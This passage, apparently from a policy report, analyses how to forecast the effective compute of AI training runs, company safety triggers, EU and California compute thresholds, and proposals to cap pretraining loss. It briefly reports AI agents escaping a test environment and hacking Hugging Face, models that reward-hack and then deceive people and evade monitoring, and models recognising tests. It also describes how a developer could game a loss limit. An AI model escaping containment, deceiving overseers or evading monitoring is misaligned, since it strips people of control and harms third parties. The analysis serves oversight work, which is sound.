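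**Withholding the largest rung** tests the forecast before the developer relies on it. The developer fits the curve without that rung, predicts its loss, and looks for another formula if the prediction is badly off. In the worked case, withholding a rung at 10^24 FLOP would test a hundredfold extrapolation, though the planned run requires another hundredfold beyond that. After the test, the developer should put the rung back and refit the curve, because the largest rung is the most informative one for the forecast. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive analysis of later training on mathematics, predictions got worse when the fit left out the largest of the small runs. Like a fresh test of a recipe, a withheld rung works only once, because a developer who tries formulas until one matches it has used it for fitting.

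**Hyperparameter transfer** means setting the learning rate and similar quantities on a small model and using a rule to convert them for a large one. Krajewski and colleagues did this with μ-parametrization, which adjusts learning rates to the width of the network so that the best setting stays about the same. According to marin-community, the optimizer in Delphi also keeps each weight matrix at its initial size, which removes one setting that would otherwise need its own rule. Hyperparameter transfer takes little compute and prevents the kind of distortion that misled Kaplan's team. However, researchers worked out the rules for familiar architectures and optimizers, so an optimizer that an agent has just written may not have one.

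The tendency of larger models to be easier to tune might not help either. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. As the model grew, tuning became much easier with one position but only slightly easier with the other. A developer would have to check which pattern a new design follows.

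**Freezing the recipe** after the ladder keeps the ladder valid for the large run, though it doesn't make any measurement more precise. The drawback is that the recipe falls behind newer ones. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, a recipe frozen for two months is about 1.5 times less efficient than the newest one. The gap would be larger if agents found improvements faster.

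A frozen recipe can also fail at full size. Marin reports training a 32-billion-parameter model largely by scaling up the recipe for an 8-billion one. That mostly worked, but the loss became unstable around steps 70,000 to 80,000, and the team changed the recipe to fix it. A developer in that position has to abandon either the run or the forecast, so it should decide beforehand which changes are allowed and which require a new forecast.

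**Tests at checkpoints** measure the actual model, so they can detect errors nobody thought of. In the worked case with q at 1.15, effective compute would pass 10^27 FLOP when the run was about 86% complete. The developer could set a rule in advance to stop the run at the halfway point if effective compute is above 4.5 × 10^26. A run with q at 1.15 would have reached about 5.4 × 10^26 by then and would be stopped. A run with q at 1.10 would be at about 3.5 × 10^26 and could continue.

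The developer has to fix the threshold beforehand because by the halfway point it will have spent half the money and will be tempted to read an ambiguous result favourably. A model looks weaker while its learning rate is still high, so the developer should make a copy, finish training it with a falling learning rate, and test that copy. Delphi's schedule lowers the learning rate over the last 20% of a run. On that schedule, a copy that ended at the halfway point would need about a tenth of the whole run's compute, which is ten times as much as the extra rung at 10^24 FLOP.

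Extrapolating the curve from a checkpoint takes less compute. Using the first 20% of each run, the NeuNeu method of Hu and colleagues was right 76.6% of the time about which of two training configurations would finish higher. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether general-purpose language models can make such forecasts. In one example, a language model forecast the loss of a very small single-layer model with an average error of 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last observed loss. The error rose to 0.58 when the language model saw only the curve, without a description of the architecture, optimizer and training budget.

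**A wider margin** covers whatever error remains, but it requires a smaller training run. Suppose the developer's best estimate of q is 1.10 and it wants to stay below 10^27 FLOP even if the forecast is too low by two standard errors. It would have to cut the run to about 40% of the planned size if it tested only at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, but could train at about 75% if it tested at 10^20 and 10^24. An extra 1% of compute on the ladder therefore nearly doubles the run the developer can justify. A margin of two standard errors is enough only if the errors are random and the exponents stay constant beyond the ladder.

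### When the recipe changes during the run

Most of these remedies fail if an agent can rewrite the training method while the large model trains. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the learning-rate schedules differed from run to run, and the agent sometimes raised a rate halfway through. When training one image generator, the agent began the final lowering of the learning rate 45% of the way through instead of the planned 75%. A rule for transferring a learning rate can't be applied if the agent sets a separate schedule for each part of the network in response to what it sees during the run.

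A ladder that measures the agent and the run together will give too low a forecast if the agent achieves more in longer runs. Bai and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Their agent's gains were smallest on the task with the fewest updates, which had 3,250, while the other tasks had roughly 8 to 120 times as many. That task also had the most heavily tuned recipe, so the effect of length alone isn't clear.

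Curves from early checkpoints become unreliable for a similar reason. The forecast in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* explicitly assumed no restart and no change of data mixture in the rest of the run. In another experiment by Bai and colleagues, an image classifier's training data included four stretches of random images and labels. The first two lowered its accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The agent then wrote and adjusted a filter for suspicious batches, after which the third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points and the fourth had no effect on it. A forecaster extrapolating from the first half of that run would have expected two more large drops.

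The agent may also change between runs. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), a second agent studies earlier runs and revises the policy that the first agent follows when it edits the optimizer. If a developer trained a ladder this way, each rung would alter the method used for the next. *RSI-Opt* also includes a control that keeps the agent's first change to the optimizer and allows no others. If this version did as well as the full agent, a developer could freeze the change and train an ordinary ladder.

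Otherwise, the developer has to rely on checkpoint tests and a margin. The tests need to be close enough together that no series of edits between two of them could take the model from a safe level past the limit, and any large edit should trigger an extra test. To choose the margin, the developer needs to know how much results vary when the same agent trains the same model several times. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments once and a few three times, which is too few to estimate that variation even for small models.

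## Company safety triggers and legal compute thresholds

The developer in the worked forecast set itself a limit in effective compute. Similarly, in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each planned to test a model for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Their later frameworks rely more on tests and reviews of existing models. Lawmakers chose raw training compute for their thresholds, which a company can calculate in advance but which leaves out any gain in efficiency.

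### Triggers based on effective compute

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It tracked effective compute through measures such as loss. It also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

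The policy also included a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning at least a factor of six in effective compute before a model became dangerous. If a model fell just short of the warning level, the danger would begin at about six times its effective compute. The next test would come at four times, leaving a factor of 1.5 for error.

That is enough for the best forecasts on a fixed recipe, where an error like Marin's 0.2% in loss corresponded to an error of about 22% in compute in the worked case, but not for a gain that grows unnoticed. If a developer assumes a gain of 3 when the true gain is 7.5, the model will have reached ten times its earlier effective compute when the developer thinks it has reached four times. Measuring loss during the run would reveal the mistake, but too late to guide the security preparations made before the run.

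OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for new evaluations after a twofold rise in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's second condition covers a sudden jump in efficiency, but only if someone recognises the breakthrough.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the factor of four but tied it to a model's results on automated tests in risky fields. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it crossed that threshold or had accumulated six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The assessment included an informal forecast of whether more training would change the results before the next assessment. Anthropic could deploy or store the model if its capabilities were far enough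 below the danger thresholds, or if the next level's stronger safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed they were enough.

### What the newer frameworks require

In its early policies, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with provisions for external review.

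| Framework | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Risk reports, planned for every three to six months when version 3 began | On a calendar, mainly for models that exist |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards for models with "High" capability | Before deployment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards for models with "Critical" capability | During development as well |
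| Google DeepMind, third framework (2025) | Early-warning tests, then a safety case once a model reaches a critical level | Tests at regular intervals, safety case before external release |
| Google DeepMind, for AI research capabilities | The same kind of safety case | Also before large-scale internal use |

None of these frameworks generally requires a developer to forecast capabilities before starting a training run. Calendar-based triggers are also weaker when methods improve quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, not counting any growth in the size of runs.

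OpenAI's rule for Critical models comes closest to needing a forecast, because safeguards have to be ready while the model is still in development. One definition of Critical, which concerns AI research, requires AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep doing so for several months. A company can confirm that only after the faster progress has happened, so it would need an earlier sign to have its safeguards ready.

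In November 2026, OpenAI described further controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Both reviews come after at least some training. During training, OpenAI relies on containment, with no live internet access and its strongest models continually testing the barriers. This protects against some forecasting errors, because a model that turns out stronger than expected is still confined, provided the barriers can hold it.

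### The European threshold and the duty to notify

The EU AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the category if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also place a model in the category based on its capabilities, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong.

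Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than its legal status as a presumption suggests, because the AI Office has limited resources and the threshold gives it a clear way to decide which models to examine. Caputo also notes that the threshold fits reasoning models poorly, because much of their ability comes from post-training or from computation during use. Compute spent on reinforcement learning can count as training compute, unlike compute spent answering users' questions.

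A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well ahead of a large run, so they will usually know before training starts that the model will meet the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore tells providers to estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run.

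This estimate is much easier than the forecasts in earlier sections. For example, a developer that plans to train a network with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens can multiply the two figures together, then by six, to get 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The duty to notify would arise even if the developer had no idea what the model could do. A more efficient training recipe wouldn't change the figure.

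The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Signatories divide systemic risks into tiers, usually by capability, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code also mentions forecasts of algorithmic efficiency as one kind of evidence for assessing risk.

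Signatories also need a safety margin between a model's assessed risk and the level they consider acceptable. The margin should allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Signatories run lighter evaluations during development at points they choose, such as set amounts of training compute, and must complete a full assessment before release.

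The Code doesn't give a number for the margin, which is reasonable because the right size depends on the evidence. In the worked case, a margin of two standard errors was a factor of four in effective compute when the developer tested only up to 10^22 FLOP, and a factor of two when it tested up to 10^24. But if a developer underestimates its error, its margin will be too small, and the regulator will have trouble noticing unless it can see the underlying runs.

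### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, but unlike in the EU, it doesn't have to notify the state before the run.

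*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to collect evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The paper discusses several choices for the law's early implementation, including which companies the rules should cover. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety of scaling, blames reliance on the compute threshold for the gap.

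SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, even for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lowering the compute threshold would bring more models under the law without changing either condition.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the state published recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework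 is getting even stronger*). Testing during training would give the state evidence about a model before its release, which SB 53 doesn't guarantee.

### McCandlish's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

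The figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it can be compared directly with SB 53's definition. Under that California law, most of the models that one of the world's leading developers released in 2026 were not frontier models. The EU threshold may still have covered many of them, but McCandlish gave no lower limit.

Anthropic didn't publish the training compute for each model. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If he is right, Anthropic's largest models make it a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report with each release applies to each model separately, so it would not have covered Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

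In March 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some probably were, but better methods evidently let Anthropic improve many of its models without exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure was 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either deal with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

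McCandlish argues for a lower threshold, but the two concerns are compatible because the same threshold can cover too many ordinary models and miss some of the strongest ones. As chips become cheaper and companies invest more, more models exceed any fixed threshold. Meanwhile, the most efficient developers can train very capable models below it.

The size of a single run is also a poor guide to how much compute a company has for research. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. As a rough estimate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, which at $2 an hour costs $140 million, or about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, other training runs and the experiments that find better recipes. A threshold for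 single runs doesn't count those experiments. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider a model's actual capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research.

### Lowering the line to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but outsiders can't check the comparison because Anthropic and the other companies keep their training compute secret.

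The estimates of yearly progress from earlier sections suggest how long a tenfold cut would last.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until a tenfold cut is used up |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 4.5 | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1 year |

By December 2026, three years had passed since Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold. Even at the slowest of these rates, efficiency would have improved about 20-fold in that time, so even a threshold of 10^25 would exempt more capable models than 10^26 did in 2023. This calculation assumes that new methods improve efficiency equally in training runs of every size. If they help less in small runs, as they often seem to, the threshold would become outdated more slowly.

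Both laws allow for revision. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the European threshold when necessary, for reasons including algorithmic improvement. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes. If AI systems speed up the search for better training methods, an annual review could be too slow. At Epoch AI's rate, the threshold would be off by a factor of ten by the next review.

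A lower threshold also covers more companies, including some with fairly ordinary models. SB 53's revenue condition limits this drawback, since the law's strictest duties would still apply only to large businesses. But the condition would exempt a small company from those duties even if it used a very efficient recipe to train a dangerous model.

### Compute as a first filter

Raw compute still has practical advantages as a threshold. Frontier training needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track. Caputo notes that this has kept the rules focused on a few large companies that can afford to comply. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and the length of the run.

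*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter and other evidence to determine what a company must do. The filter should be set low because a harmless model that is selected only undergoes some unnecessary tests, while a dangerous model that is missed may never be tested by anyone outside the company.

Effective compute seems to be a better filter because it includes efficiency gains. Suppose two companies each train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, one using the reference recipe and the other using a recipe with an efficiency gain of 10. Both models are below California's threshold, but the second has an effective compute of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the threshold, so a law written in effective compute would cover it.

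| | Raw compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Countable from the plan | The developer has to estimate the gain |
| What an inspector needs | Records of chips and running time | The recipe, a reference recipe and test runs of both |
| A better recipe | Leaves the figure unchanged | Raises the figure |
| An AI agent edits the method during the run | Leaves the count valid | Makes the earlier estimate unreliable |

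The second company would also have to report its own gain, and even honest estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, as in the worked forecast. A company close to the limit would have an incentive to choose the reference recipe, test text and fitted curve that gave the lowest figure. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the reference in advance and auditing the small runs, but it would need both staff who could train models and access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Limits on pretraining loss don't require an estimate of the gain, but they can be applied only once there is a model to measure.

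A low threshold for raw compute, followed by capability tests during training and before internal use, seems the most practical combination. It doesn't require knowing the gain from a new training recipe in advance. It will still miss a model that a new recipe makes dangerous below the threshold, so the regulator also needs the power to examine smaller models when other evidence suggests a problem. The European law already gives the Commission such a power through its right to designate models.

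Compute also matters for international agreements because countries could verify limits on training by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worries that the disclosure weakens such proposals, particularly Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

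Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the newest methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. These figures are guesses, and the margin shrinks as efficiency improves further. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

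### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November, four days before McCandlish's disclosure, Anthropic's chief executive proposed federal rules that depend less on the size of a training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and may push a bill through.

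Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for models at commercial release. Those assessments examine a finished model, so they don't require a forecast. A legal speed limit would apply earlier. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, compared with the 90 days Amodei proposes for everyone. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because a company that waits 90 days while its competitors don't could lose its lead, but it has therefore not yet shown that the longer wait is workable.

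Unlike compute thresholds, a waiting period would help with forecasting by giving the developer time to test the new model, including how well it finds better training methods, before the model starts changing those methods. Sixty to 90 days might also be enough to train a new ladder, though 14 days probably wouldn't be. But people and older models could continue the research during the wait. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, methods would improve by a factor of about 1.1 in 14 days, 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90.

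The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". If the company measured strength by compute, a model trained with a new, more efficient method might not trigger the wait, even though it could be the best at finding further improvements. Capability tests would work better here than before training, because the model already exists.

Amodei would also let the government block risky training. An official deciding before a run starts would have to forecast the model's capabilities, because there would be no finished model to test. The official would have only the compute plan, the results of smaller runs and the company's estimate of the gain. Embedded evaluators could help substantially if they could see the original runs and check whether the training recipe had changed since.

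Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability alone isn't enough. Under such a law, a developer that stayed below every compute threshold could still be liable for harm if it had failed to take reasonable care, such as by ignoring evidence that its new training method was far more efficient than its old one.

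## The proposal to limit training by pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, he proposed that developers agree not to train past a certain pretraining loss until they had made a stated advance in understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a rule based on effective compute, this limit doesn't require an estimate of how much a new training recipe improves effective compute. That estimate is least reliable when AI systems devised the recipe.

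### What Pachocki proposes

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers could train up to the next limit after reaching an agreed milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared norms for evaluating new models and challenging their safety cases to be ready by the time anyone first uses those models.

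He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test set reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He extrapolates this from recent progress, in which lower losses came with better reasoning and then with new mathematics. He also expects that by then the main auditing methods will work less well and models will be better at detecting when someone is testing or training them. If models become both more capable and harder to check as loss falls, that is a good reason to tie the limit to monitoring.

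That window is a warning that something important may happen soon, not a measured level of danger. The evidence for it is thin. It comes from one company's models, and nobody has a theory for why the figure should be 0.70 rather than 0.73 or 0.65. Pachocki doesn't propose 0.70 as the first limit and would leave the figure to an industry standard.

### The advantage over compute

Suppose a developer expects a run to finish at a loss of 0.76, but an AI agent has made an unrecorded change to the recipe with a compute-equivalent gain of 6. The run uses the same amount of training compute, so the change wouldn't affect whether it crosses a compute threshold. If we assume, for illustration, a loss floor of 0.3 and a scaling exponent of 0.1, the run would finish at about 0.68, inside Pachocki's window. Anyone who measured the loss would see the difference, even if nobody understood the change or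 knew that the agent had made it.

Loss also reflects compute that compute rules can leave out. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute, and most rules count only the small model's run. Biden's executive order also left out the compute spent on generating synthetic data. For the model phi-4, that compute came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. If such methods make a base model better at predicting the test text, its loss falls regardless of where the compute was spent.

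A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made a similar point in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for slowing development but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the speedup in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The advantage applies only to gains that lower loss on the test text. OpenAI measures loss on code, so a training recipe that greatly improved a model's knowledge of virology might barely change that loss.

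### Measuring the loss is easier than forecasting it

Compute has one practical advantage over loss because, as Epoch AI notes, developers roughly allocate it before training starts. They learn a large model's loss only by training it, at least in part. To obey a limit on loss, a developer must therefore either predict the loss before the run or stop the run before the loss falls below the limit.

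A developer can predict the loss very accurately when the recipe is fixed. Marin's forecast was off by 0.2%, which would be 0.0014 at a loss of 0.70. But if nobody has tested the recipe at several sizes, the prediction has all the problems of the worked forecast, and the developer has to rely on stopping the training run.

Stopping close to the limit is fairly easy, because loss falls slowly late in a run. On the invented curve above, going from 0.71 to 0.70 would take 28% more compute, which leaves plenty of time to measure the loss again. At the very end of training, however, the falling learning rate makes the loss drop faster, so a model at 0.72 might finish at 0.69. The rule would have to state whether the limit applies to the unfinished model or to a copy that has gone through this last stage. If an agent can rewrite the training method during the run, the developer would also need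 to measure the loss after every large edit.

Reliably stopping a run at the limit prevents a forecasting error from producing a base model better than the agreement allows. If a developer assumes a gain of 2 and the true gain is 6 at every size, the run reaches the limit after a third of the planned compute, and the developer has reserved too many chips. The developer can also prepare its security for a model exactly at the limit, without knowing where the run would otherwise have ended. However, the developer will be tempted to continue, because it will have paid for chips that it is no longer allowed to use for that run.

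None of this tells the developer what a model at the limit can do, which still needs a forecast of its own.

### Reinforcement learning escapes the limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most serious is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Sina Finance, points out that a limit can even block the wrong model. Based on the published figures, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed o3, which scored 149.

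One reply is that the base model may limit what later training can achieve. Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. If that is right, progress at a fixed pretraining loss should eventually slow.

Ivanov's study of open-weight models suggests how much a cap would help in the meantime. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models, released over 18 months, to their release dates and the loss of their base models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if this result carries over to the leading companies, and adds that this would be better than nothing.

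Even that may be too optimistic. The data begin in January 2025 and include only reasoning models, so they leave out the jump in capabilities that came from inventing them. OpenAI's models gained about 18 ECI points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. That is nearly three times Ivanov's rate. A cap would also give companies a reason to move researchers and chips into post-training, and Ivanov is especially unsure that the figure would hold if they did.

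Pachocki's "other measurements" could be used to set a second limit, on what the finished model can do. Without one, a developer could pretrain a model to a loss just above the first limit and then do as much reinforcement learning as it liked.

### Could a cap make training more dangerous?

Kaplan also worries that if a cap stops companies from improving pretraining, they will scale up reinforcement learning instead. He warns in his post that this "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

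Reinforcement learning rewards a result, and a model can sometimes get the reward without doing what the developer wanted. The Sina Finance commentary cites research Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring. A model has fewer chances to gain from such behaviour during pretraining, because it only predicts existing text.

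The weight of this objection depends on how much a cap would change what companies do. They already invest heavily in reinforcement learning and would probably continue without a cap. But a company that had to stop pretraining early would have idle chips, and reinforcement learning is an obvious use for them. The objection therefore supports limiting post-training too, rather than leaving pretraining unlimited.

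Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, a problem Lorica takes from Anthropic's reply. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a basic fault of rules that restrict models but not research. Suppose developers wait at a loss of 0.70 for a year while methods become ten times as efficient, which is Epoch AI's best guess for a year's progress in all of training. With an exponent of 0.1, the next run with the same compute would finish at about 0.62 if the floor is 0.3, or 0.66 if it is 0.5. That drop is about as large as those Pachocki associates with major new capabilities. A second limit slightly below the first would prevent a drop that large if developers stopped there too.

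### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies normally want a low loss, but under a cap they would have a reason to report a high one. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the capabilities that matter. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable.

A subtler trick is to raise the model's loss by making it less confident. This works because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. For the same reason, perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, according to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). Suppose the next token is always one of two, and a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the one that turns out to be right 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.50. If the developer flattens the probabilities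 to 0.67 and 0.33, the loss rises to 0.54, though the model still prefers the same token every time. The developer can undo the change later with a single setting. A similar 9% rise would make a model with a loss of 0.69 appear to have a loss of 0.75.

An outside tester could catch this by rescaling the probabilities and recording the lowest loss. It would be harder to catch a developer that excluded code resembling the test set from pretraining and taught it to the model afterwards. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known data set would be trivial, but thinks pretraining perplexity is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

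### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so The Rupture Brief objects that every company would be scoring itself. Their tokenizers also differ. The table shows three invented models on the same 1,000-byte passage, where total loss is the sum over all the passage's tokens.

| Model | Total loss | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
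| A | 200 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 200 | 300 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C | 180 | 250 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

A and B predict the passage equally well, but B's tokenizer splits it into more tokens, so B's loss per token is lower. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop B's training but allow C's, even though C predicts the passage best. Measuring loss per byte avoids this problem because the number of bytes depends only on the text. For A's tokenizer, which averages four bytes per token, a limit of 0.70 per token equals 0.175 per byte, and all three models' losses are still above that.

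Without this correction, a common limit would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, because Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens from the same text. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly responded to such criticism, saying that the correction isn't hard and that the company wasn't making a specific proposal.

The use of different test texts is a bigger obstacle. According to oaoage, Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even the slopes need to be corrected for tokenizers, because if one tokenizer splits the text into 20% more tokens, the same improvement looks a sixth smaller. Don't Worry About the Vase accepts each company's own trend as a starting point. That is enough to notice an acceleration, but enforcing a common limit requires testing every company's models on the same text.

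Ivanov's study suggests such a test is feasible. It measured open-weight models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text newer than any of their training data, and the losses on these three kinds of text correlated strongly. For closed models, an outside body could keep new text secret and run the measurement itself. This would also make it harder for a company to prepare its model for the test.

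### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would combine several measures. oaoage lists a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability tests would detect gains from reinforcement learning, and evasion tests would check for the weakness that Pachocki wants developers to fix before going further. But both kinds of test need a trained model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

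Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first measure is the most useful for forecasting. If AI systems start to find better training recipes faster, it could rise before the next large run, and the developer could widen its margin of error.

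Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the measures. They could also compare the training recipe used for a forecast with the one used in the large run, which is impossible from a published loss curve alone. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman mentions an outside verifier.

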